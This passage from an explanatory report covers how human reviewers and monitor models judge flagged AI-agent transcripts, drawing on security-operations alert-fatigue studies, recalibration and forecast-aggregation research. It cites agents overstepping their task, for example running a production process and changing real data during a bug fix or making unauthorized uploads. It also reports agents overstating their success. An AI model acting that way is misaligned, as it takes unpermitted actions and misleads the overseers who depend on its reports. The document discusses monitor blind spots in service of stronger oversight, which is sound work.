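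The previous model's rate of misbehavior may not hold for a new model, but it is still useful evidence. Suppose 0.1% of the previous model's transcripts were bad, and a random audit of 500 transcripts from the new model finds four bad ones. The audit alone gives an estimate of 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The company could treat the old rate as an earlier audit that found one bad transcript in 1,000. Combining the two audits gives five bad transcripts in 1,500, or 0.33%, and the practice rating of 60% then converts to about 2%. If the new model is very different, the old rate should get less weight. Treating it as an audit of only 100 transcripts gives an estimate of 0.68%.

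The audit has to use full investigations and an unchanged definition of misbehavior. If the company estimated the rate from its reviewers' own ratings, reviewers who had widened their idea of misbehavior would raise the estimate, which would then raise every corrected rating. To detect such a change, the company could have reviewers rate the same few dozen resolved transcripts every few months, mixed in with new ones. If the ratings of those transcripts rise, the reviewers' standards have probably changed.

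## Alert fatigue in security operations centers

Security analysts do work much like reviewing AI agents. They read alerts from automatic tools and decide which to escalate, though most alerts turn out to be harmless. Many analysts complain of alert fatigue, a decline in attention or response after many alerts, most of them false. Researchers have measured the number of alerts better than the fatigue, and some of what looks like fatigue is a result of the numbers alone or a sensible reaction to unreliable alarms. Asking analysts for probabilities would address only part of the problem.

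### How a security operations center works

Tools in a security operations center record logins, connections and file changes on an organization's computers and compare them with detection rules. One rule might raise an alert when the same account logs in from Seattle and Moscow within two hours. A first-line analyst then checks who owns the account and whether the logins have an innocent explanation, such as software that disguises a user's location. The analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to a senior colleague.

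In AI review, a monitor model does the job of the detection rules, and the reviewer that of the first-line analyst. Analysts and reviewers both depend on facts that the alert leaves out. An analyst may need to know that an employee is traveling, and a reviewer may need to know that an engineer approved an upload.

A correct alert doesn't guarantee a response. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount how attackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013. Target's new software detected the malware, and the company's analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

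Outsiders probe most networks constantly, so security analysts treat failed attacks as background noise. For reviewers of AI agents, though, an agent's failed attempt to get around a restriction may itself be misbehavior.

### Four years of alerts at one center

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from the center that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The center, which has nine staff, received about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and more than 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. In the later period, an automatic system blocked the source addresses of 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day. If all nine staff had divided these among themselves and done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had 19 seconds for each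 alert.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. Outside firms testing the center's defenses with its permission set off 2.7 million benign triggers. The researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a benign cause, so 49% is a minimum. The center's staff didn't always know the explanation. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a staff member had set up and never documented.

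The 0.01% figure is easy to misread as the rate of attacks, because only three attacks produced those 1,114 alerts. A single break-in through a database account with no password produced 1,101 of them. Without that break-in, the figure would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in 1.1 million. A company reviewing AI agents could see a similar jump if one agent repeated a forbidden command a thousand times, so it should count incidents as well as flags.

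The 0.01% figure is also not a good guess at the base rate for AI review, because an agent's failed attempts might count as bad. If failed attacks counted as bad here, more than a quarter of these alerts would be bad.

Yang and colleagues also compared the alerts with all 11 successful attacks that the center knew of between 2018 and 2022. Four did not show up in the alerts. In all four, someone misused a stolen account, for example to take data or send phishing emails, and the center learned of it from users or other outside sources. An analyst who judged every network alert perfectly would still have missed these attacks, and better probabilities from reviewers of AI agents would likewise not help with cases that the monitor never flags.

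One of the four involved cryptocurrency mining, and the center responded by writing a new rule. When someone else later mined cryptocurrency on its machines, the rule raised one alert on a day with nearly 25,000 others, and the center found the case from that alert. Whether people notice the right alert therefore depends on how clearly it stands out as well as on how many others there are.

The center discovered about two-thirds of the attacks in its longer records on the day they began, but the 28 investigations with usable dates took 53 days on average. A company that gives its investigators five working days to decide whether an agent misbehaved may need to allow more time for serious cases.

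These figures come from one research network that is unusually open to outsiders, and they leave out alerts from individual computers. They are better evidence about the kinds of alerts analysts face than about how many alerts a company's AI reviewers should expect.

### What "99% false positives" means

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven centers. The figure in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team still had to look at them. In the survey, one person reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

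The interviewees disagreed about what a false positive is. One manager described rules that correctly found vulnerable versions of Java, which many companies still had. Another rule searched for "drop table", a database command attackers use to delete data, and raised an alert whenever a customer's shop sold a certain kind of table. Some people would call all of these false positives because nobody needed to act. Others used the term only when the tool had made a mistake, and they considered most harmless alerts to be benign triggers.

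If a false alarm is any alert on a harmless case, benign triggers are false alarms too, but they need a different remedy. A more accurate detector won't remove them, because the detector already correctly identifies what happened. Context, such as a list of approved exceptions, would help.

Reviewers of AI agents need a form that can record when a flag is accurate but the action was permitted. Suppose a monitor flags an agent's upload to a public website, and the reviewer finds that an engineer had approved it. If the form offers only "true positive" and "false positive", the reviewer will probably choose "false positive". Engineers who use these labels to improve the monitor may then train it to ignore uploads. The form could instead ask whether the agent did what the flag describes, and then ask for the probability that the agent lacked permission.

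Researchers also disagree about whether false positives are the main problem. In a 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, people who worked in security operations centers did not consider them a significant issue, which surprised many academics. The difference in definitions may partly explain this, since someone who regards benign triggers as correct alerts will count fewer false positives. Yang and colleagues consider missed attacks equally concerning. These views are compatible, because a team can be overwhelmed by accurate but useless alerts while its tools miss a stolen password.

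Pressure at work also affects what analysts escalate. Some interviewees who monitored other companies' networks said that analysts passed on many doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing something. Other centers judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards speed. Reviewers of AI agents who are afraid of missing something would probably report probabilities that are too high, and those judged by how many cases they close might enter whatever number lets them move on.

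### How much precision falls without any fatigue

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested what happens when more alarms are false. They analyzed results from 51 people, recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a university. Each person judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities, using a guide to travel times and other clues. In one group 25 of the alarms were false, and in the other 43 were. The participants did not know these numbers or receive feedback during the main task.

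| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 47 percentage points lower in the second group. Precision depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the analyst's judgment, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much of the gap comes from the mix.

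In the first group, the odds that an alarm was real were 25 to 25, or 1. Among the alarms that people escalated, the odds were 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so escalation multiplied the odds by four. The second group started with odds of 7 to 43, or about 0.16. Multiplying those odds by four gives 0.65, a precision of 39%.

People with the same skill would therefore have gone from 80% to 39%, which accounts for 41 of the 47 points. The group averages suggest that the other six points don't reflect worse judgment, since they imply that people escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second. The second group passed on more false alarms only because it saw so many more.

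Layman and Roden found no significant difference in the share of real alarms that people escalated. The medians were nearly equal, but the means were 78% and 69%. Each person in the second group had only seven real alarms, so each miss lowered that person's score by 14 points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real decline.

The second group also took 40% longer, and the mix of real and false alarms may again be the reason. People spent an average of 15.6 seconds per alarm in the first group and 21.4 in the second. If each false alarm took about 24 seconds to rule out and each real one about 8 seconds to recognize, the difference in mix would produce both averages even if nobody slowed down. This is a guess, because the researchers did not report separate times for real and false alarms.

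The main task took most people less than 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show how a month of false alarms affects an analyst. It does show why a company shouldn't take falling precision alone as proof of fatigue. If a new AI model misbehaves less often, its reviewers' precision will fall even if they are just as attentive as before.

Average confidence was 3.84 out of 5 in both groups. That isn't necessarily miscalibration, because the groups made about the same share of correct decisions. But in the second group, roughly 94% of dismissals were right, compared with about a third of escalations, so people should have been far less confident when they escalated. The overall average doesn't show whether they were. A suspicion probability would, since a reviewer could escalate a case while reporting a 30% chance that it was bad.

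An earlier experiment that Layman and Roden describe supports practice with many bad cases. Dutt and colleagues trained one group on a set of alerts in which 52% were threats and another on a set in which 12% were. On a test with 32% threats, the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Real queues contain a far smaller share of bad cases than the test, so such training would still need a correction for the base rate.

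### Right decisions with the wrong reasons

Working analysts often judge an alert correctly without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own center's records. They had their usual tools and 30 minutes. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

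The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). They explained 57 of those 60 decisions, and 22 of the explanations (39%) were correct. They therefore gave both the right decision and the right reason in less than a third of all cases.

The gap was widest for a benign trigger. A developer's computer had made unusual outside connections that a firewall rule allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one explained why. Some said the activity had felt normal. When a scheduled security scan set off alarms, all 12 were right and eight gave the correct reason, because the center's equipment list identified the scanner.

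More experienced or more confident analysts didn't reliably give better explanations. One of the weakest performers finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without examining the details of the alerts. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the equipment list, and they had trouble finding it in the time available.

The 39% may understate what the analysts knew. The researchers rejected explanations that only restated the alert or said that everything was normal. An analyst in a hurry might write such an explanation despite knowing more. The three people who graded the explanations initially agreed on 82% of their judgments. Six cases at one center are also too few to estimate a general rate.

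It is risky to base a suspicion probability on a feeling that something is normal. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of approved uploads may rate the next one 0.5% because it looks familiar. That rating will be well calibrated as long as nearly all uploads are approved. If engineers stop approving them, the uploads will look just as familiar, and the reviewer will keep typing 0.5%. A reviewer who checked each upload for approval would notice the change.

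A company could ask reviewers to give a short reason with each probability and have investigators grade the reasons for a sample of cases. The grades would also help trainers decide what to teach, because a reviewer who gives good probabilities for bad reasons needs training in reasoning rather than more feedback on calibration.

### How exclusions accumulate

Analysts who keep seeing the same benign trigger can tell the rule to ignore it. For example, if a rule raises an alert whenever someone deletes an important scheduled task, and every antivirus update deletes a few, an analyst can add an exclusion for those updates. This shortens the queue and does no immediate harm.

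In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined what happens to these exclusions afterwards by analyzing 8,234 changes to a public collection of detection rules over nine years. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

Contributors were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion when it affected the only rule in the collection for a certain attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this is because people usually review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. Also, no one is responsible for removing an exclusion later, though someone is responsible for adding it when the noise appears.

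An old exclusion can still be valid, since the antivirus software may still delete those tasks at every update. The study also covers a shared public collection of rules rather than a working center's private ones, and the program that identified the exclusions made some errors. The study shows that people rarely revisit exclusions, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they miss as a result.

Companies that monitor AI agents will face the same temptation, and the usual measure of a monitor's quality, the share of its flags that are right, will strengthen it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 flagged cases are bad, and the company excludes a category that accounts for 490 of the flags and three of the bad cases. Seven bad cases remain among 510 flags, so the share has risen from 1% to 1.4%. The monitor appears to have improved, but the company now misses three bad cases that it used to see.

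A safer exclusion would have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The company could also keep sending reviewers a small random sample of the excluded cases. The reviewers' suspicion probabilities would give an early sign that a category had stopped being harmless.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

Another way to help people with unreliable alarms is to show how likely each alarm is to be real. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such "likelihood alarm displays". Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. An automatic monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The displays could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

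Later experiments mostly found that likelihood information makes responses more selective. With this information, participants in Bustamante and Bliss (2005) responded to fewer alarms overall but to more of the true ones. The benefit was greatest when they were busy.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) shows where the improvement comes from. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students handled orders while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. Each of the system's three versions raised 68 alerts. One version showed the same red light for every alert, and the others divided the alerts into two or three levels. Participants could repair a container or ignore the alert, but couldn't inspect the container first.

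| Alert levels | Chance that the alert was right | Alerts that participants acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | 18% | 1 of 34 |

With one level, participants could not tell which alerts to ignore. The response counts work out to about 35 wrong decisions per person with one level, 22 with two and 18 with three. Both decreases were significant, but they came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers people missed did not clearly change.

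The students who ignored 30 of the 68 red alerts show what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, but they weren't necessarily tired or careless. They lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, and each alert was more likely to be wrong than right, so ignoring all 68 would have been the best strategy. Reviewers who dismiss most of a monitor's flags may be making a similar calculation. That is a mistake if they treat a missed case as no worse than a wasted investigation.

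A single alert level may be enough to get this benefit. Participants with three levels ignored nearly all of the lowest alerts, as if they signaled no problem. In a follow-up experiment, *Do we really need more stages?*, a single-level alarm with a stricter threshold improved overall discrimination, as the three-level system did, and led to the fewest misses. Participants apparently took its alerts more seriously because they were right more often.

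Other results are less favorable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, found no benefit from adding a third level to a two-level system. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search baggage images with help from a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Graded warnings made no clear difference at 70% and 80%. At 90%, people did worse with graded warnings than with plain ones, and worse than the system would have alone. Only six people worked at each accuracy level, so this could be chance, but it suggests that expressions of doubt can lead people to overrule an accurate system.

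Showing people how likely each alert is to be right probably helps them choose which ones to answer. It mainly saves them needless responses, and there is little evidence that it prevents misses. In the two experiments that reported the share of bad cases, it was 30%, and in one of them even the lowest-likelihood alerts were right 18% of the time. People would probably ignore an alert with a 0.5% chance of being right, but these results don't show anything more about how they would treat it.

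These displays also differ from a suspicion probability in that they show a person a machine's assessment rather than giving the company the person's own. A company could use the monitor's score to order the queue but hide it until the reviewer has answered, as in the practice session.

### Whether asking for probabilities would relieve fatigue

No study appears to have tested whether giving probabilities tires analysts more or less than giving yes-or-no answers. The extra work depends mostly on how many cases people see. Suppose a probability takes 10 seconds longer than a click. At the Illinois center, 10 seconds for each of the 14,000 alerts left after automatic blocking would add about 39 hours of work a day, more than half the hours nine people can work. At OpenAI's reported rate of about seven alerts a day, the extra work would take just over a minute.

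Companies should therefore ask for probabilities only near the end of the pipeline, after software has grouped duplicates and removed the most obvious benign triggers. Reviewers could also rate a group of near-identical flags once, as long as someone still checks a few individually.

Reporting probabilities might relieve one source of strain in borderline cases. An analyst who must choose between "escalate" and "close" takes the blame for such a case either way. A reviewer who can report a 4% chance that the case is bad doesn't have to pretend to be certain, and the company decides whether 4% is worth an investigation. This would help only if managers accept that some cases rated 4% will turn out to be bad. If they punish the reviewer each time one does, reviewers will soon rate everything higher.

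Asking reviewers for probabilities won't provide missing context or shorten the queue, the two problems analysts complained about most. It also gives tired reviewers a new shortcut, because they can enter the base rate for every case, as Ben did, and still look perfectly calibrated.

A company could detect reviewer fatigue by planting cases with known answers throughout the working day. If a reviewer gives bad cases 40% and harmless ones 2% in the morning, but gives both about 5% by late afternoon, the reviewer has stopped telling them apart. Yes-or-no answers would reveal the same decline more slowly, because they record only whether the reviewer found each case suspicious enough to flag.

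A company could test whether probabilities are worth the effort by randomly assigning half its reviewers to give them and half to answer yes or no, using the same queue for several weeks. It would compare the time per case, the share of seeded cases each group escalated, and how both changed over a shift. Both groups would need to escalate about the same number of cases, since otherwise the group that escalated more could catch more bad cases without paying closer attention.

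## Correcting and combining reviewers' reports

A company could have software correct reviewers' probabilities instead of teaching reviewers to give better ones. For example, the software could turn each of Carl's 60% ratings into 30%. This takes none of his time and works well as long as his errors stay the same. But like calibration feedback, it needs investigated cases, and it can't make up for anything he failed to notice. A colleague might have noticed what he missed, so a company may gain more by combining several people's reports.

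### Fitting a correction

Carl used only three ratings, so a short lookup table would correct them. Most reviewers use many values, so the company needs a recalibration curve, a rule fitted to past reports that converts any stated probability into an estimate of how often such cases are bad. One common rule works with odds:

corrected odds = *c* × (stated odds)ᵃ.

The multiplier *c* raises or lowers all the ratings together. The power *a* makes them more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1. Carl's ratings are too high throughout, so correcting them takes only the multiplier. Dividing his odds by four brings all three ratings close to the truth.

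| Carl's rating | Stated odds | Odds divided by 4 | Corrected rating | Share that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.0204 | 0.0051 | 0.51% | 0.5% |

His corrected ratings imply 24 bad cases instead of 72, and 24 is the right number.

Software usually finds the best *c* and *a* by logistic regression, a method closely related to Platt scaling. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports that the standard version of Platt scaling, which uses probabilities instead of odds, can't properly correct a model that is perfectly calibrated on data with an artificially high share of bad cases. Practice sets for reviewers are this kind of data. Working with odds avoids the problem, because a change in the base rate multiplies the odds by a constant.

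Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher rating never means a lower chance of misbehavior, and fits the rest of the curve's shape to the data. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), it tends to overfit when there are few cases. Suppose the company audits 200 of the 800 cases that Carl rated 2% and finds no misbehavior. Isotonic regression would then turn every 2% into 0%, although four of the 800 cases involve misbehavior.

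Even a single multiplier takes many cases to estimate. If the company fully investigated all 1,000 of Carl's transcripts, the usual approximation would give a range of 2.6 to 6.3 for the number to divide his odds by. With 100 transcripts, only two or three of them bad, the range would be 1 (no correction) to 16. It would be safer to start with one correction for the whole team and adjust it for each reviewer as their record grows.

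No such curve can improve discrimination, because it never moves a lower-rated case above a higher-rated one. Carl's AUC stays at 0.86.

### The Canadian forecasts

The best-known correction of professionals' probabilities comes from Mandel and Barnes' study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts. Fifteen analysts made the forecasts over about six years, using nine values from 0 to 100%. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.94, but their probabilities were too cautious. Events they called 75% likely tended to happen more than 75% of the time, and events they called 25% likely tended to happen less than 25% of the time.

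Mandel and Barnes used the formula above with *c* fixed at 1, so that 50% stays at 50%. They tried powers from 1 to 3, and 2.2 worked best. A power of 2.2 turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. The typical gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which only moved each forecast to another of the unit's nine values, reduced the gap to 4.6.

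The researchers chose the power using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so the correction would probably improve new forecasts somewhat less. They advised other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

Applying the formula to reviewers' reports would badly distort them. It would turn a 5% suspicion into 0.15%, and Ana's perfectly calibrated ratings would then imply about six bad cases instead of 24. The simpler version is no safer, since it turns 10% into 0% and 90% into 100%.

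The formula pushes every probability away from 50%, which suited the Canadian forecasts because events and non-events were fairly evenly mixed. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes the adjustment more precisely as a push away from the prior probability, which for a reviewer is the base rate. If 1% of cases are bad, a reviewer who says 5% is expressing suspicion. If that reviewer is as underconfident as the Canadian analysts, the 5% should be raised, but the formula lowers it. Applying the same power to the ratio between the stated odds and the base-rate odds raises it to about 28%.

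### Objections to correcting people's numbers

*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) gives a mathematical reason to distrust recalibration curves. Suppose exactly one of four explanations must be true, and someone gives each a 25% chance. A curve that turned every 25% into 10% would make the four add up to 40%. The same argument works for any number of equally likely possibilities, and combining possibilities extends it to other probabilities. So if both the original and the corrected numbers must always obey the laws of probability, the curve has to leave every probability unchanged.

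The proof assumes that the correction depends only on the number, not on what it describes. Kadane and Fischhoff accept that a forecaster who predicts rain too often could correct an 80% chance of rain to 70%, and the 20% chance of dry weather to 30%. This exception applies to suspicion probabilities because they always concern the same kind of event. Correcting Carl's 60% for "bad" to 30% changes his implied 40% for "harmless" to 70%, so the two still add up to 100%.

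Their practical objection is harder to answer. The probabilities people report depend on how hard they expect the questions to be, which values the form offers, and other details of how they are asked. A correction fitted to hard cases could adjust probabilities in the wrong direction on easy ones. A company that changes its form or monitor, or starts using a new AI model, should therefore check whether the old correction still works.

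Training can also make a correction wrong. If Carl sees his calibration curve and starts writing 30% where he used to write 60%, software that still divides his odds by four will turn the 30% into 10%. Mandel and Barnes describe a similar risk with readers of intelligence reports, who may have learned to adjust a cautious unit's forecasts in their heads and would do so even after the forecasts had been corrected.

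Kadane and Fischhoff would rather get better probabilities in the first place, through prompt, unambiguous feedback and incentives to be candid. But a company that can't give reviewers such feedback will also struggle to fit a correction, because both require knowing which cases were bad. Most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*), so they don't know what they would need to correct.

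### Structured thinking against arithmetic

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared a popular thinking technique with statistical correction in an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts were given a puzzle about a man who belonged to one of four tribes. They knew how large each tribe was, how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these characteristics the man had. They gave a probability for each tribe, and the researchers compared these with the answers from Bayes' rule.

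Half of the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that US and British intelligence handbooks recommend. The analyst draws a table of explanations and evidence, marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The other analysts worked however they liked.

| Probabilities | Average error (percentage points) |
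|---|---|
| With the technique | 26 |
| Without it | 21 |
| All 50 analysts | 23 |
| All 50, adjusted to add up to 100% | 15 |
| Average of all 50 adjusted answers | 9 |

The technique didn't help. The other group did better, though the difference could be due to chance. Analysts who used the technique were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

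The adjustment helped because the analysts' four probabilities added up to an average of 177% with the technique and 154% without it, instead of 100%. When the researchers asked only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, the two answers added up to nearly 100%. This is a good reason to make a reviewer's separate probabilities for a violation, a mistake and a permitted action add up to 100%.

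Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining two or three analysts. That benefit is less impressive than it looks, because Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much. Random numbers did this because they average out to the same probability for each tribe, and the right answers (8%, 15%, 46% and 31%) were not extreme.

Answering 25% four times would have given an error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the error in the typical analyst's adjusted answers. Random numbers couldn't put the tribes in the right order, but averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the order, which shows that the analysts had some knowledge to pool.

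This was a single puzzle with all the evidence laid out, so the percentages won't carry over to transcripts. For reviewers, the better ordering matters most, because a company needs to know which cases to investigate first.

### Combining two reports of 5%

Suppose 1% of the cases in a stream are bad, and two well-calibrated reviewers each give a transcript a 5% chance of being bad. The average of their reports is 5%, but that may be far too low.

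Each reviewer started from odds of 1 to 99 and ended at 5 to 95, so each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. If they found the same evidence, such as the line where the agent mentions a rule against uploads, the second report adds nothing and the combined probability is 5%. If they found fully independent evidence, the company should multiply the starting odds by 5.2 twice, which gives odds of about 0.27, or a probability of 21.5%.

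Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere in between, since they read the same transcript but may notice different things. The general rule is

combined odds = base-rate odds × (likelihood ratio)ᵏ,

where *k* is 1 if the two reviewers share all their evidence and 2 if they share none. With *k* at 1.5, the answer is 11%.

Evidence can overlap even when people observe different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each gives a two-thirds chance that tomorrow's flip will too. The combined forecast should be two-thirds if they saw the same flip and 75% if they saw different ones. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would give 80%, which is too high even for different flips, because each flip is evidence about tomorrow's only through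 what it shows about the coin. Similarly, two reviewers might find different clues that an engineer gave no permission, without those clues being independent evidence that the agent knew this.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) showed mathematically how the right adjustment to an average forecast depends on the overlap in the forecasters' information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from teammates who work closely together need little adjustment, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Reviewers who have read the same transcript and the same monitor's explanation are closer to teammates. A company could make their evidence more varied by having one reviewer start with the agent's actions and another with the engineer's instructions and permissions.

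Plain averages can also overstate the probability of rare events. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors push an average toward 50%, because a rating near 0% has little room to err downward. If three reviewers say 0.5%, 0.5% and 20%, the average is 7%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 1.8% and the median is 0.5%. None of these methods is right in general. The third reviewer may have been careless, or may have been the only one to read the last page of the transcript, so someone should ask that reviewer before the software combines the numbers.

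### Sixteen models as judges

Monitor models also differ in how harshly they judge. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research had 16 models score 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions. An AI model had inserted a problem into each transcript, such as an exposed password or an unauthorized deletion. The scores, from 1 to 10, measured how severe a problem was, not how likely it was.

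Some judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, were consistently harsh, while others, such as the Claude models, were consistently lenient. In one case, an agent's task was only to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production process and changed real data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 because the fix worked and little harm resulted, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7. A company that sent every case scored 7 or higher to reviewers would catch this one only if it used GPT-5.5 rather than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

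The models' errors were also correlated within some families. Apollo Research compared each score with the reference and found error correlations of up to 0.78 between different Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, but no such pattern among Gemini models.

Averaging helps less when judges' errors are correlated. If two judges make equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging reduces the typical error to √((1 + *r*)/2) of its original size. That is a reduction of 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 6% if the correlation is 0.78.

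Averaging different models consistently worked better than averaging several runs of one model, because repeated runs remove a judge's random errors but not its tendency to be harsh or lenient. All the best combinations included models from different families. But ranking improved only slightly, with the correlation with the reference ranking rising from 0.90 for the best single model to 0.92 for the best combination of three. Apollo Research also chose these combinations using the same transcripts it scored them on.

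The reference scores came from a more elaborate process that also used AI models, which were told what the inserted problem was. Staff checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the reference in 99, but the judges and the reference could still share mistakes. Human reviewers who took the same course could also share mistakes, so a company shouldn't treat their agreement as proof that they are right.

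### Whether reviewers should see the monitor's score

If the company plans to combine a reviewer's probability with the monitor's score, the reviewer should answer before seeing the score. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and the reviewer's reading and the monitor's score are independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.2. The correct combined probability is 21.5%. A reviewer who sees the score first may sensibly report 21.5%. If the software then counts the score again, the result will be 59%.

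People also shift their answers toward an AI's after seeing it, as in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. Recording their own answer first didn't prevent this, but it does preserve an estimate that the AI hasn't influenced.

AI reviewers may have the same weakness. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a coding agent's chance of success before it started or after they saw its finished work. In one case, a model gave 45% beforehand because the agent would need to know an obscure setting, but 82% after reading plausible-looking code, which failed. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before they saw the work, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

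A reviewer who doesn't see the monitor's score may miss something the monitor detected. The company could ask the reviewer for one probability before showing them the monitor's score and explanation and another afterwards, and keep both. Comparing them with the results of investigations would show whether the second probabilities are better.

Learning how to combine the two sources also takes data. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, assume that a person forms their confidence before seeing the AI's. If each has ten levels, there are 100 combinations to learn about. They prove that the task becomes much easier if cases that both the person and the AI find more suspicious are always at least as likely to be bad. But their proof assumes that the person learns the outcome every time, and reviewers don't.

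### Agents' confidence in their own work

An agent's own claim that it succeeded deserves little weight when combined with reviewers' reports. Kaddour and colleagues had models review their own solutions to 100 programming tasks.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

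Recalibration reduced GPT's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. But its AUC was only 0.58, so the corrected probabilities are little help in telling which solutions work, and someone who gave every solution 35% would do almost as well.

Asking the models to look for bugs also made them less confident. For GPT, confidence fell equally for good and bad solutions, so recalibration could achieve the same effect better. For Gemini and Claude, it fell more for bad solutions, which suggests that they had found real problems, though the difference could be due to chance.

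The study also shows that agreement can be misleading. Before starting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of them, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Multiplying the models' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would have produced near-certainty in the wrong answer. These models are no longer the newest, and finishing a task differs from behaving well, but reviewers who read an agent's optimistic final summary face the same problem.

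### Blame and payment

Blame can distort the numbers of a reviewer who judges perfectly. Suppose managers treat a missed bad case as ten times as serious as a false suspicion, and Ana wants to minimize her expected trouble. If she believes the chance is *q* and reports *r*, her expected penalty is

10*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*².

This is lowest when she reports ten times the odds she believes. She would report 4.8% when she believes 0.5%, and 34% when she believes 5%. Her 1,000 ratings would imply 126 bad cases instead of 24.

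Managers usually become stricter after an incident and relax later, so the blame changes and software can't simply divide her odds by ten every time. Mandel and Barnes mention that intelligence agencies similarly swing between tolerating misses and tolerating false alarms, and suggest that an objective record of accuracy might help. They also found that analysts were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because the analysts had to defend those forecasts to skeptical readers.

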